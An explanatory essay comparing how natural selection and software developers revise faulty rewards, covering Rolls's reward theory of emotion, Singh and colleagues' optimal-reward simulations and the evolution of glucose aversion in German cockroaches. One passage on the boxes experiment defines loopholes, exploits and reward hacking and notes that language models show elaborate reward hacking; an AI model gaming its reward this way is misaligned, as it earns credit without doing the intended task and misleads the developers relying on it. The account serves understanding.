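# Revising a faulty reward by natural selection and by developer patches

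## Why rewards need revising

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A developer writes the rule that produces the reward. Animals also learn from rewards, as when a hungry rat works for food or a child works for praise. What an animal initially finds rewarding comes from its genes, which natural selection has shaped over many generations.

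A sweet taste is a reward that stands in for surviving offspring, and a high score on a software test is one that stands in for software that works. The reward and the result it stands for usually go together. When they don't, an agent that learns well tends to follow the reward, and its behaviour is likely to stay wrong until the reward changes. Natural selection changes rewards through differences in reproduction, while developers change them deliberately, usually after seeing the behaviour go wrong.

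### Goals from the genes

Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist at the Oxford Centre for Computational Neuroscience, explains emotion in terms of reward. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) defines a reward as anything an animal will work for and a punisher as anything it will escape or avoid. He describes emotions as the states that follow when a reward or punisher arrives, stops or fails to arrive. For example, winning a lot of money produces happiness, and the end of a pain produces relief. Losing an expected reward produces anger if the animal can do something about it and sadness if it cannot.

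*Emotion, representation, and consciousness* (2000), a commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, disputed this definition. It accused Rolls of "behaviorist prejudice" and argued that reinforcement and causation are not enough to define emotion. Rolls also makes a claim about where an animal's goals come from, which could be true even if his critics are right about what an emotion is. This second claim is the one that matters for revising rewards.

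Primary reinforcers are rewards and punishers that an animal does not have to learn, such as the taste of food when it is hungry, a pleasant touch, or pain. Rolls estimates that there may be about 100, with different genes underlying each. An animal learns to want everything else in two stages. First it associates a neutral stimulus with a primary reward, as when the sight of a fruit comes to predict its taste. Then it learns which action will obtain the reward, such as picking the fruit from a tree or paying for it in a shop.

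Genes that make sweetness rewarding do not need to specify how to get sweet food from a tree or a shop. In *Emotion and decision-making explained*, Rolls (2014) argues that fixed responses would be inflexible as environments change over evolutionary time, and would take more genetic information to encode, with more room for error. In *Emotional Brain*'s later account, *Evolution of the Emotional Brain*, Rolls (2017) argues that specifying the goal is simpler than specifying a detailed response to every stimulus, and leaves the animal free to learn whatever action works. Not all animals fit this argument equally well. Rolls notes that goal-directed choice is usual in primates, while fixed action patterns, such as pecking in birds, are more common in other animals.

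An animal with many goals also needs a way to choose among them. In Rolls's account, the genes scale the rewards against one another so that the animal picks each about as often as is useful for its reproduction. Satiety helps because a food loses its reward value after the animal has eaten it for some minutes. Other foods keep theirs, so the animal moves on to something else.

A weak point of this arrangement is that the parts of the brain that choose actions have to treat whatever reaches them from the reward systems as a goal worth pursuing. According to Rolls, amphetamine and cocaine act where reward signals pass into the control of action. This stage comes after the brain has computed satiety, which may be why craving for these drugs does not wear off the way appetite for a particular food does.

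Changing a reward may not change behaviour right away, because actions can become habits. An animal that is still working for a goal stops as soon as the goal loses its value, for example because the experimenter has already fed it as much of that food as it wants. After long practice the same action becomes a habit, and Rolls reports that the stimulus then keeps triggering the response even though the reward is now worth nothing to the animal.

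Humans, and perhaps some other primates, can also plan several steps ahead and turn down a reward set by their genes in favour of their own long-term interests. The Oxford Centre for Computational Neuroscience's page for one of Rolls's books illustrates this with Ulysses, who asks his crew to tie him to the mast before he hears the sirens. The ropes stop him from acting on the song's attraction, but the song remains just as attractive to him and to the next sailor.

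### Designers and natural selection

A developer who builds a reinforcement-learning system specifies what counts as success and leaves the actions to learning, because nobody can write out the right response to every situation the system will meet. Rolls argues that genes also specify goals rather than actions, partly for the same reason.

Natural selection resembles a developer only in part. A developer is an external designer who has a purpose before the system exists, can compare the system's behaviour with that purpose, and can rewrite any part of the reward that she thinks is at fault. Natural selection has no purpose. Some variants of a gene leave more copies than others, and the rewards that those variants produce become more common. Selection favours variants that increase fitness, meaning expected reproductive success. An animal feels hunger, pain and attraction, but it receives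 no signal of its fitness.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what a developer wants or what natural selection favours. Sweetness is a proxy for nourishment, and passing a test is a proxy for writing good software. A policy is the behaviour an agent has learned, as distinct from the reward it learned from. The two are easy to confuse because people usually infer an animal's rewards from its behaviour. But two agents with the same reward can learn different policies if they learn in different places or have different abilities, and an agent with a sensible reward can learn a useless policy.

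### The best reward for a given learner

Even an ideal designer would often do better to reward a proxy than fitness itself. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, explains why. They were interested in curiosity and play, which psychologists call intrinsically motivated because animals do these things for their own sake. Monkeys, for example, will work for hours at mechanical puzzles that bring them no food. The paper treats the reward itself as something to optimise.

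The set-up has four parts. There is an agent A, with a fixed way of learning and fixed senses. There is a set R of rewards that the agent could have. There is a range of environments, each with some probability of being the one in which the agent lives. And there is a fitness function F, which gives a score to a whole life. Put an agent with reward r into one of the environments and let it learn. Everything that it observes and does from beginning to end makes up its history, h, and F(h) is the score of that history. The best reward is then

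best r = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R.

Here E[F(h)] is the average score that agent A achieves when it learns from r, taken across environments and chance events within a lifetime, and "arg max" means the r for which that average is highest. F only measures the outcome, and the agent never learns from it.

The set R includes a reward that tracks fitness as it accrues, for instance by giving one point for each child born. By definition, the best reward in R does at least as well as this fitness-based reward. Whether the gap between the two is ever large had to be tested by experiment, and Singh and colleagues found a case in which it is very large.

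In one simulation, a bird looks for worms in a 3 × 3 grid, where walls divide the rows into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the far end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. The bird lives for 10,000 steps, and its fitness is the number of worms it eats.

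The bird learns by counting what happened after each action in each situation. It builds a model of its world from those counts and, at every step, plans the best course according to the model. The model wrongly treats what the bird can currently sense as a complete description of the world, so it cannot represent that a corridor the bird has just checked is still empty. Instead, it predicts food in places where the bird has eaten before.

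The researchers considered rewards with two components. One rewarded the bird for being full, which it is for a single step after eating each worm. The other rewarded novelty by the formula 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after one step gives 0, after ten steps 0.9, and after a hundred steps 0.99. The search varied the weights on the two components, and the researchers averaged the results over 200 sampled environments.

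| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

A bird whose reward matched its fitness exactly ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. It got stuck because its model kept predicting food where there was none and its reward gave it no reason to look elsewhere. A bird that moved at random ate more than fifty times as many worms. A bird with the best reward ate almost seven times as many as the random one. The best reward was far larger for novelty than for food, but the small reward for eating was still necessary because without it the bird would rarely have eaten a worm it was standing on.

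The fitness-based reward matched exactly what the researchers counted, but it failed because this particular learner could not use it to reach a good policy. Researchers often add "shaping" rewards, which speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Those would not have helped here because, as Singh and colleagues point out, the best policy the bird could compute under the fitness-based reward was the one that got stuck. A useful reward therefore had to make a different policy best.

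The researchers included novelty as a possible part of the reward because they expected exploration to help, so the search only determined its weight. They looked for the best weights by sampling many combinations, without breeding or mutation. The experiment therefore shows that the best reward for a limited learner can be very different from fitness, but it doesn't show whether natural selection would find such a reward.

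Singh and colleagues accept that a plain fitness-based reward would be enough for a learner that had a long enough life in a stable world and a method sure to converge on the best policy. They cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that an agent with a complete understanding of the world would do strictly better by aiming directly at its number of descendants than by valuing proxies such as food and sex. On this view, proxies exist because learners are short-lived and know too little.

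A reward is therefore good only for a certain kind of learner in a certain range of environments, and a change in either can make it a poor one. A taste for sugar that served an animal well when sugar was rare may harm it when sugar is everywhere. Even an improvement in the learner can have this effect. If the simulated bird were given a memory for the corridors it has already checked, the large reward for novelty might lead it to find fewer worms. A reward may also have been poor from the start, if the process that produced it tried only a few alternatives.

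### Two loops

This framework has two nested searches. The inner loop is learning, in which the policy changes while the reward stays fixed, and it happens within one life or one training run. The outer loop changes the reward itself. Each trial in the outer loop needs a complete run of the inner one, because a reward can be judged only by the behaviour it teaches. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards and had to simulate whole lifetimes of learning for each one.

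The loops capture different kinds of fact. In that experiment, the agents got their food from boxes, whose positions varied from one world to the next. In every world they had to open a box before eating, and the best reward came to include a reward for opening boxes. Each agent had to learn the route to the boxes for itself. Rolls's account of animals makes a similar division, in which genes make sweetness rewarding and the animal learns from experience where to find fruit.

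Natural selection is one kind of outer loop. Animals whose genes give them slightly different rewards learn and behave differently and leave different numbers of offspring, so the mix of rewards in the population shifts. This happened in cockroaches that came to find glucose repellent after people put it in poisoned bait. Developers run another kind of outer loop when they train an agent, examine some of what it does, and change the reward if they dislike the result. They can also keep the reward and change the task or the training method, an option that has no exact counterpart for a genome.

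Natural selection and developers also differ in what serves as F. For natural selection, F is reproduction, which happens whether or not anyone measures it. For developers, F is their own judgement of what they wanted, which they can seldom write down in full. Even if they could, using it directly as the reward could train a bad policy, as the simulated bird shows. In practice, they write a proxy that the agent can learn from, and they check the results against their judgement as often as they can.

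### Loopholes and exploits

The experiment with the boxes also shows how a proxy can fail. Each world was a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of its corners. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped once the box was fully open, so an agent had to open the box and eat on the next step. An open box had a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of meals. Agents with a fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. With the best reward, which was given for opening boxes as well as for eating, agents moved back and forth between the two boxes and ate more.

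Some of the other rewards that Singh and colleagues tried led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time. These agents opened a box but did not take the time to eat. Presumably the rewards were too high for open boxes and too low for eating.

Terms from later work on AI safety fit the paper's case, although the paper does not use them. A loophole is a flaw in a reward or training environment that lets unintended behaviour score well. A training environment is a task together with the program or model that scores attempts at it. Here the loophole is that opening a box is rewarded whether or not a meal follows. An exploit is behaviour that uses a loophole, in this case opening the box and walking on. Reward hacking means earning high reward through an exploit without doing the intended task. Developers have since encountered far more elaborate forms of reward hacking in language models.

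In such a case, the agent has successfully learned a policy that its reward favours, and further training under the same reward will only make it better at opening boxes. Someone can see the fault by comparing the agent's history with the reward's purpose. A developer who counted meals would reject the reward at once, but one who recorded only how often the boxes stood open would keep it and rank it above the best reward that the search found.

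## How natural selection changes a reward

By counting meals, a developer can see that a reward for opening boxes has gone wrong, but natural selection can change a reward without this count.

Natural selection can change a reward only if animals differ in their genes. An allele is a variant of a gene. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and the two may be the same allele or different ones. Suppose one allele of a taste gene makes a certain sugar pleasant and another makes it unpleasant. Two animals with different alleles will learn to look for different foods in the same kitchen. If the sweet food is poisonous, the animals that dislike it will tend to live longer and have more young, so their allele will be more common in the next generation.

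An animal born with a taste for the poisoned food usually keeps it for life. The population's taste changes because other animals replace that one. Nothing in the process identifies the fault. An allele that makes the food taste bad can spread, but so can one that makes its carriers too timid to approach the food or able to break down the poison. Which alleles spread depends on which ones exist, how many offspring their carriers leave, and chance.

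### The arithmetic of a spreading allele

The selection coefficient, written s, is the proportional fitness advantage of one allele over another. If s is 0.1, each copy of the favoured allele leaves an average of 1.1 copies in the next generation for every one that a copy of the other allele leaves.

Let p be the frequency of the favoured allele, meaning its share of all the copies of that gene in the population. The ratio of favoured copies to other copies is then p/(1 − p), and each generation multiplies this ratio by 1 + s. After t generations,

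p_t/(1 − p_t) = (1 + s)^t × p_0/(1 − p_0).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so ln(p/(1 − p)) rises by ln(1 + s) each generation. The ratio p/(1 − p) is 1 to 999 at an allele frequency of 0.1% and 1 to 1 at 50%. For an allele to go from 0.1% to 50%, the logarithm has to rise by ln 999, which is about 6.91. When s is 0.1, it rises by 0.0953 per generation, so this takes about 72 generations.

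Converting generations into years requires a generation time. For the German cockroach, a common household pest, it is about two and a half months, based on a laboratory strain that went through about 150 generations between 1989 and 2020 (Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and Schal, 2023, *Gustatory polymorphism mediates a new adaptive courtship strategy*). For humans, the table assumes a round 25 years.

| Selection coefficient | Generations from 0.1% to 50% | German cockroaches | Humans |
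|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 years | 250 years |
| 0.1 | 72 | 15 years | 1,800 years |
| 0.01 | 694 | 143 years | 17,350 years |

Most of this time passes while the allele is still rare. With s at 0.1, the allele takes about 49 of the 72 generations to reach 10%, and only 23 more to reach 50%. The rise then slows, and going from 50% to 99.9% takes another 72 generations.

Poisons can produce much larger coefficients than the ones in the table. If a poison cut the old allele's contribution to the next generation by 90% and left the new allele's untouched, the new allele would have an s of 9 and would go from 0.1% to 50% in three generations.

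The formula assumes that s stays the same across generations and that each copy of the allele has the same effect, so an animal with two copies has twice the advantage of an animal with one. It also assumes that animals mate at random, that none arrive or leave, that generations do not overlap, and that the population is large enough for chance effects to average out. Real populations break all of these assumptions to some degree, so the results are approximate.

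A rare allele spreads much more slowly if it has no effect until an animal has two copies. When its frequency is 0.1%, about one animal in 500 carries a single copy and only one in a million carries two, so almost none of its carriers would benefit. If having two copies gave an advantage of 0.1, the allele would take about 10,000 generations to reach 50%, compared with 72 for an allele that works in single copies. Chance would probably eliminate the slower allele long before then.

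### Waiting for a suitable mutation

The table starts from an allele frequency of one in a thousand. If the allele doesn't exist yet, a mutation must first produce it, which can take far longer than the allele then takes to spread.

A population of N breeding animals has 2N copies of each gene. If a suitable mutation arises in each copy with probability u per generation, the population gains an average of 2Nu new copies of the allele per generation. Most of them soon disappear, because the animal carrying a new copy may die young or pass on its other copy, however useful the new one is. A new allele with a small advantage s has a probability of about 2s of escaping this early loss, by a standard approximation in population genetics. The average wait for a mutation that survives is therefore about 1/(4Nus) generations.

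If N is 10,000, u is one in 100 million, and s is 0.1, the wait is 25,000 generations, or about 5,000 years for cockroaches and 625,000 years for humans. A population of 10 million would wait only 25 generations. The wait is also shorter if many different mutations would have the same useful effect, because u is then larger. These inputs are illustrative, but they show why a population that already contains a suitable allele can respond to a new danger much sooner than one that doesn't.

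### Poisoned sugar

German cockroaches live almost entirely in buildings, and people have long tried to poison them. Commercial baits transformed this effort in the mid-1980s by combining an insecticide that cockroaches do not avoid with a food they like, typically corn syrup, which contains the sugars glucose and fructose. The baits worked very well because young cockroaches must eat to grow and adults must eat to breed.

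Within a few years, some of the baits stopped working. Wada-Katsumata and Schal (2024), in *Glucose aversion*, trace the discovery to a Florida population, collected in 1989, that shunned the bait. The entomologists Silverman and Bieman showed that these cockroaches rejected glucose and had inherited the aversion rather than learned it. The cockroaches had no special ability to break down the insecticide and would have died if they had eaten it.

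For most cockroaches the taste of glucose is a primary reward. It was a useful proxy for food until people began to mix glucose with poison. After that, a cockroach that liked glucose and was good at finding it was more likely to die than one that refused it.

Breeding experiments pointed to a single major gene. When researchers crossed purebred averse cockroaches with normal ones, all the offspring avoided glucose. When they crossed those offspring with one another, three-quarters of the next generation avoided it. Ross and Silverman (1995), in *Location of Glucose Aversion Gene on Linkage Group-VIII of the German Cockroach*, called the gene Glu and described it as semi-dominant, meaning that one copy of the aversion allele has a weaker effect than two. According to Wada-Katsumata, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in the Peripheral Chemosensory System Drive Adaptive Shifts in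 Food Preferences*, glucose deters cockroaches with two copies ten times as strongly as those with one. But one copy is enough to make a cockroach refuse a strong glucose solution, so the allele could protect its carriers while it was still rare.

The dates allow a rough estimate of how strong the selection was. About 20 laboratory generations fit between the mid-1980s and 1989. For an allele to go from 0.1% to 50% in that time, the selection coefficient, s, would have to be about 0.4. Both frequencies are guesses, and cockroaches in a cool building may breed more slowly than those in a laboratory, which would require a larger s. Still, a coefficient of this size is plausible when cockroaches that eat the food often die.

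Other populations had the trait too. Silverman and Ross (1994), in *Behavioral Resistance of Field-Collected German Cockroaches*, reported bait avoidance in cockroaches from places as far apart as Florida and South Korea. They found it in populations previously treated with toxic baits and saw no such pattern in untreated ones. In the latest survey that Wada-Katsumata and Schal cite, 37% of 19 field populations contained glucose-averse cockroaches. Averse cockroaches made up 0.5% of a Moscow strain and 30% of one from Puerto Rico. Since one copy of the allele is enough for aversion, the 30% figure would correspond to an allele frequency of only about 16% if the cockroaches mated at random.

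Nobody knows where the allele came from. Silverman and Ross speculated that it might be much older than the baits, because some plants contain toxic compounds that include glucose, and a distaste for glucose could have protected the cockroach's ancestors from them. If so, many populations may already have carried the allele at a low frequency when the baits arrived. The allele could also have arisen by a separate mutation in each affected population, but that would have had to happen several times within a few years.

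Glucose aversion was only one way cockroaches could adapt to poisoned bait. *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests with New Synergists* (Ahmad, Panhalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes cockroaches that avoid the insecticide chlorpyrifos itself, and others that have become resistant to several insecticides. The bait posed a similar problem in each case, but different alleles spread.

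### How glucose came to taste bitter

Cockroaches taste food with tiny hairs, many of them on the mouthparts. Each hair there contains several nerve cells, including one that responds to sugars and one that responds to bitter substances such as caffeine. Activity in the sugar cell leads the cockroach to eat, and activity in the bitter cell leads it to refuse.

*Changes in Taste Neurons Support the Emergence of an Adaptive Behavior* (Wada-Katsumata, Silverman and Schal, 2013) reports recordings from these cells. In normal cockroaches, glucose excited only the sugar cell. In glucose-averse cockroaches, it also excited the bitter cell, and the sugar cell responded more weakly. Fructose excited only the sugar cell in both kinds, and both ate it. The allele therefore changed the value of glucose and left the rest of the system mostly unchanged.

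Glucose does not harm glucose-averse cockroaches. When researchers injected it, bypassing the mouth, it affected neither the insects' health nor their feeding preferences. The new taste does not indicate whether food contains insecticide. It protects cockroaches only because bait manufacturers happened to use glucose, and it also makes them refuse harmless food that contains glucose.

How the bitter cell came to respond to glucose is still unclear. Robertson, Baits and colleagues (2018), in *Enormous expansion of the chemosensory gene repertoire in the omnivorous German cockroach*, give two possible explanations. The bitter cell may have started to produce a receptor normally found in the sugar cell, or one of its own receptors may have changed so that glucose now activates it. There are many candidate receptors because the cockroach's 431 taste-receptor genes could produce 545 different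 ones, most of them probably for bitter substances.

Methyl β-D-glucose, a chemical relative of glucose, excites neither the sugar cell nor the bitter cell in normal cockroaches, but it excites the bitter cell in averse ones. If the bitter cell had simply acquired the normal glucose receptor, it should not respond to this compound, just as the sugar cell does not. Wada-Katsumata and colleagues treat this as only tentative support for a changed receptor over a misplaced one, since a misplaced receptor might also have altered.

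### Learning and digestion extend the aversion

The changed taste also affects which smells a cockroach learns to like or avoid. Both kinds of cockroach initially prefer the smell of chocolate to vanilla. In an experiment that Wada-Katsumata and colleagues describe in their 2018 review, averse cockroaches encountered the smell of chocolate together with glucose. After an hour they avoided the smell, and they went on avoiding it for three days. Normal cockroaches learned to like smells that came with glucose. An averse cockroach can therefore learn to avoid a bait without tasting it, and perhaps also a similar-smelling bait that contains no glucose.

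Selection, the outer loop, had changed only a single taste, and each cockroach learned for itself which smells to avoid.

Digestion extends the cockroach's aversion to sugars that contain bound glucose, such as maltose and sucrose. Averse cockroaches readily begin to eat these sugars. Wada-Katsumata and Schal (2021), in *Salivary Digestion Extends the Range of Sugar-Aversions in the German Cockroach*, found that averse females stop within seconds because enzymes in their saliva split the sugars and release glucose. When the researchers blocked some of these enzymes with the drug acarbose, the females again accepted maltose and sucrose mixed with saliva.

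This side effect protects cockroaches from baits made with maltose or sucrose, since they stop before eating much. It also protects the young, which feed on adults' droppings and can die from the insecticide they contain. In experiments that Wada-Katsumata and Schal review, averse young rejected the droppings of females that had eaten bait containing glucose, sucrose or maltose. They accepted droppings from females that had eaten fructose bait, and many died.

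### What happens when the bait is gone

In a kitchen without poisoned bait, a cockroach that refuses glucose gives up good food for no benefit, so selection favors the old allele. If that allele has an advantage of 0.1, the allele for aversion falls from 50% to 0.1% in 72 generations, the same time it would take to rise from 0.1% to 50% with an equal advantage.

Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2017) followed such a reversal for a year in *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes*. They set up 48 caged populations, each with five males and five females from an averse strain and the same number from a normal one. None of the cages contained poison. Twelve populations received ordinary rodent chow, twelve received chow with 20% glucose, twelve received chow with 20% fructose, and twelve received both the glucose and the fructose chow.

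After six, nine and twelve months, the researchers removed all the adult males from each cage and offered them a blue glucose solution, which turned the guts of those that accepted it blue. A male accepts glucose only if both his copies of the gene are the normal allele. Each cage began with equal numbers of the two alleles, so if neither had an advantage and the cockroaches mated at random, one-half times one-half, or 25%, of the males should have accepted it. The table compares the actual share with that expectation.

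| Food | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow with glucose | Above 25% | Above 25% | Above 25% |
| Chow with fructose | No clear difference | No clear difference | Above 25% |
| Choice of glucose or fructose food | No clear difference | No clear difference | Above 25% |
| Plain chow | No clear difference | No clear difference | Above 25% |

The share of normal cockroaches rose soonest on diets where glucose was unavoidable, and by the end of the year it had risen on every diet. A year is about five generations at the rate the laboratory strain breeds. By the formula, an advantage of 0.1 for the normal allele would raise the share of glucose-accepting males from 25% to 38% in that time.

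Part of the disadvantage comes from slow growth. When Jensen and colleagues raised young cockroaches separately on each food, averse ones on the glucose diet took longer to reach adulthood than those on other diets, and fewer of them survived than normal cockroaches on chow or fructose food. Averse and normal females both produced about 40 young per egg case, so a difference in fertility does not seem to explain the result.

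The late decline on plain chow and fructose is harder to explain, because averse cockroaches grew at a normal rate on those foods. Jensen and colleagues suggest that crowding was the cause. The cages started with 20 cockroaches and ended with more than 2,000 on average, while the weekly ration stayed the same. In the later months the cockroaches finished it within about two days, and mainly adult females reached it. A small weakness might matter under these conditions even if it made no difference when food was plentiful.

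With twelve cages per diet, chance is unlikely to explain why they all changed in the same direction. Other genetic differences between the strains are a more serious concern. The normal strain had lived in laboratories for more than 60 years and the averse one since 1989, so they probably differed in many genes besides the one for glucose, and some of the normal cockroaches' success may have come from those genes. The averse cockroaches did worst on glucose, the food they refuse, which is the clearest evidence that the aversion itself was harmful.

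Jensen and colleagues propose an experiment to measure how often people would have to put out glucose bait to keep the averse allele at an advantage. The formula gives a first estimate. Suppose that s is 1 in a generation with bait, and that the normal allele has an advantage of 0.1 in every generation without it. One generation with bait raises the logarithm by 0.69, and each generation without bait lowers it by about 0.095. One generation with bait therefore makes up for about seven without it, so treating a building once every 20 months would keep the allele from declining.

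### A cost in courtship

The aversion also interferes with mating. A courting male raises his wings and exposes a gland on his back that produces a sugary secretion. The female climbs onto his back to eat it, and while she feeds, he reaches under her and takes hold. If she stops too soon, the pair fails to mate.

The secretion contains maltose and a larger sugar, maltotriose, both made of glucose units. In *Rapid evolution of an adaptive taste polymorphism disrupts courtship behavior*, Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and colleagues (2022) showed that an averse female's saliva turns this gift bitter while she eats it. In successful matings, normal females fed for about six or seven seconds at a time and averse females for less than four. In tests with one male and one female, about half of the averse females mated with normal males, compared with more than 70% of normal females.

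To check that taste was responsible, the researchers added fructose, which averse cockroaches like, to the glands of normal males. Averse females then fed for longer and mated more often. The researchers also interbred the two strains to mix their other genes, and found that females highly sensitive to glucose still fed briefly and mated less. This is better evidence about the gene than a comparison of the two strains alone.

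The males of the averse strain had also changed. In 2023, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues found that the secretions of normal males contained five times as much glucose and 1.3 times as much maltose as those of averse males. The secretions of averse males contained 2.5 times as much maltotriose, which saliva breaks down more slowly than maltose. Averse males also took hold of an averse female within 2.2 seconds, while normal males needed between 3.3 and 3.9 seconds of feeding. As a result, averse males mated about as often with averse females as with normal ones.

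The allele for glucose aversion did not cause these changes. The researchers interbred the strains for eight generations, then separated the descendants into a line that accepted glucose and one that refused it. Males from the two lines had similar secretions and took hold of females equally fast. The researchers concluded that other genes had caused the changes, and that alleles of those genes had spread because they helped males mate with averse females.

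That explanation fits the direction of the changes, but it rests on one averse strain and one normal strain, and two small populations can diverge by chance over decades. The averse strain had also lived under unusual conditions, because its keepers gave it poisoned glucose bait every generation or every few generations. Almost every female that a male met was averse, so any allele that helped males mate with averse females had a steady advantage. The same allele would have less effect in a building where most females still like glucose.

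Experiments have given conflicting results on how averse males fare with normal females. In the 2022 and 2023 tests, they did about as well as normal males. But when Jensen and colleagues left each normal female overnight with one male of each kind, normal males fathered offspring significantly more often. If averse males do equally well, they can carry the allele into populations that have never been exposed to glucose bait. But if normal females favour normal males, mating selects against the allele while it is rare, and the bait has to kill more cockroaches for the aversion to spread.

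## Why a harmful evolved reward can persist

Glucose aversion spread among cockroaches within a few years of the first sugary baits. This happened quickly because the baits killed often, they killed many cockroaches before they had bred, and some populations probably already carried an allele that made glucose taste bad. When one of these conditions is missing, a harmful preference can last for thousands of generations, or until the population dies out.

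### Maladaptation and evolutionary traps

A maladaptation is a trait that lowers fitness in the present environment relative to some alternative. Singer and Parmesan (2019), in *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host*, call an organism maladapted when researchers can show that other forms of the same species are better adapted to the same environment. By this test, a maladapted population can still grow if conditions are so easy that even poorly suited animals have many offspring.

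An evolutionary trap is a situation in which a once reliable cue leads animals to prefer an option that now lowers their fitness. Biologists often say "ecological trap" when the option is a place to live or breed. Caddis flies, for example, lay their eggs in water, which they recognise by the polarised light it reflects. Glass reflects polarised light too, and Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, cite a report of caddis flies that mate and lay eggs on panes of glass. In Australia, native snakes and lizards ate the cane toad, a highly poisonous newcomer, and their numbers fell sharply, according to Pelletier and Coltman (2018), in *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?*

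### No variation to select

Selection acts on inherited differences, and two-spotted spider mites may have had too few of them when Mortier and Bonte tried to change which plant the mites choose. These mites are a common greenhouse pest with a generation time of about two weeks.

The researchers bred twelve populations from a stock that had lived on tomato. In each round they put 100 females from each population on a strip of film between a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf. In four populations, only the females on tomato after 24 hours became parents of the next generation. In another four, only those on cucumber did. In the last four, the researchers alternated between the two plants. All the young grew up on tomato.

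After ten rounds, the mites still tended to choose cucumber, and this preference had not clearly changed in any group. It was harmless at the start, when females produced about as many young on one plant as on the other. It had become harmful by the end because females now did worse on cucumber, probably as a result of chance genetic changes in small populations.

Selection in this experiment was about as strong as it could be, since females that made the wrong choice contributed nothing to the next generation. Mortier and Bonte therefore suspect that the mites had too little genetic variation in their preferences. They inferred this from the lack of change and did not measure how mites inherit a preference. They also found that mites raised on cucumber chose it more often than mites raised on tomato did, so the preference depends partly on experience. A harmful preference that depends on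 experience can fade without genetic change, because the few animals that end up on the better plant have more young, and those young grow up preferring it.

### Rare harm and late harm

The selection coefficient is an average over all the carriers of an allele. If a preference halves the number of young an animal has, but only in one carrier out of a hundred, an allele that removes the preference has a selective advantage of about 0.005. The allele would take about 1,400 generations to go from a frequency of 0.1% to 50%, or about 35,000 years in humans.

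Harm that comes after an animal has had its last offspring doesn't directly affect how many copies of its genes it leaves. The harm can still reduce that number if it stops the animal from helping its children or grandchildren survive.

A study of bighorn sheep in Alberta suggests how much the timing of death matters, although it concerns horns rather than a reward. Hunters could shoot a ram once its horns had reached four-fifths of a full curl, usually at four to six years old. After that, it had a 40% chance of dying in each hunting season. Long horns do not help a ram reproduce until after age seven, so many long-horned rams died before their horns had helped them reproduce. Pelletier and Coltman report that horns became 2.6 cm shorter for genetic reasons within two or three generations. In 1996 the authorities raised the limit to a full curl, which let rams live further into their best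 breeding years, and the genetic decline stopped. Hunters also killed fewer rams after the change, so the later age of death may not explain the whole result.

### Small advantages and chance

Some animals leave more young than others by chance alone, and in a small population chance can outweigh a small advantage. Geneticists measure the effect of chance by the effective population size, N, the number of breeding animals in an idealised population where chance has as much effect as in the real one. N is usually well below the actual number of animals. As a rough rule, chance dominates when the selection coefficient s is below 1/(2N).

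The rule comes from comparing a useful allele with a useless one. A new allele with no effect on fitness has a probability of 1/(2N) of eventually replacing all the others, because each of the 2N copies in the population is equally likely to be the one that takes over. For a new allele with advantage s, a standard formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives

probability = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

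The table applies the formula to an effective population size of 10,000, for which the threshold is 0.00005.

| Advantage s | Compared with the threshold | Chance of taking over, relative to a useless allele |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | One-tenth | 1.1 times |
| 0.00005 | Equal | 2.3 times |
| 0.0005 | Ten times | 20 times |

In a population with an effective size of 100, the threshold is 0.005. The allele from the earlier example, which prevents a rare harm, would only just reach it. Small populations also lose the genetic variation that selection acts on. Pelletier and Coltman cite a comparison across 140 species of marine fish, in which overfished populations had 12% less allelic diversity.

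### Preferences that still help elsewhere

Whether an allele spreads depends on all its effects together, so selection can maintain a preference that is harmful in one situation if it is helpful in several others.

Kruitwagen, Beukeboom and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance*, simulated a trap of this kind. Parasitoid wasps lay eggs in other insects, and their young kill the host as they develop. When a new insect species arrives, local wasps often attack it even though their young cannot survive in it.

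Each simulated wasp inherited a preference, q, between −1 and +1. A wasp with q = 0 accepted every patch it came to, one with +1 accepted only patches of the original host, and one with −1 accepted only patches of the new host. Each wasp also inherited a physiology that allowed its young to develop in the original host, in the new host, or more slowly in both. At the start, every wasp accepted every patch but could use only the original host, so the half of the patches that held the new host were traps. The researchers ran each combination of settings 30 times, for 1,000 generations each time.

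When finding a patch took little time, wasps evolved to avoid the host their young could not use. When it took almost four times as long, complete avoidance had generally not evolved after 1,000 generations. Wasps that could use both hosts also did better when searches were long, and they would lose offspring by refusing a patch. A wasp restricted to one host would still save time by refusing the other, but this matters less when it spends most of its life searching.

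In another version of the model, an attack killed the new host even when the young wasp also died. With preferences held fixed, the original specialists often persisted because their useless attacks killed hosts that more versatile competitors could have used. The model assumes that wasps reproduce as clones, and its penalties are illustrative. It shows that selection can leave a wasteful preference in place, but not how often this happens in nature.

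### When the environment changes again

An allele with an advantage of 0.1 that starts at 0.1% reaches only 1.7% after 30 generations. If the environment then reverses and the other allele gains the same advantage, another 30 generations will return the first to 0.1%.

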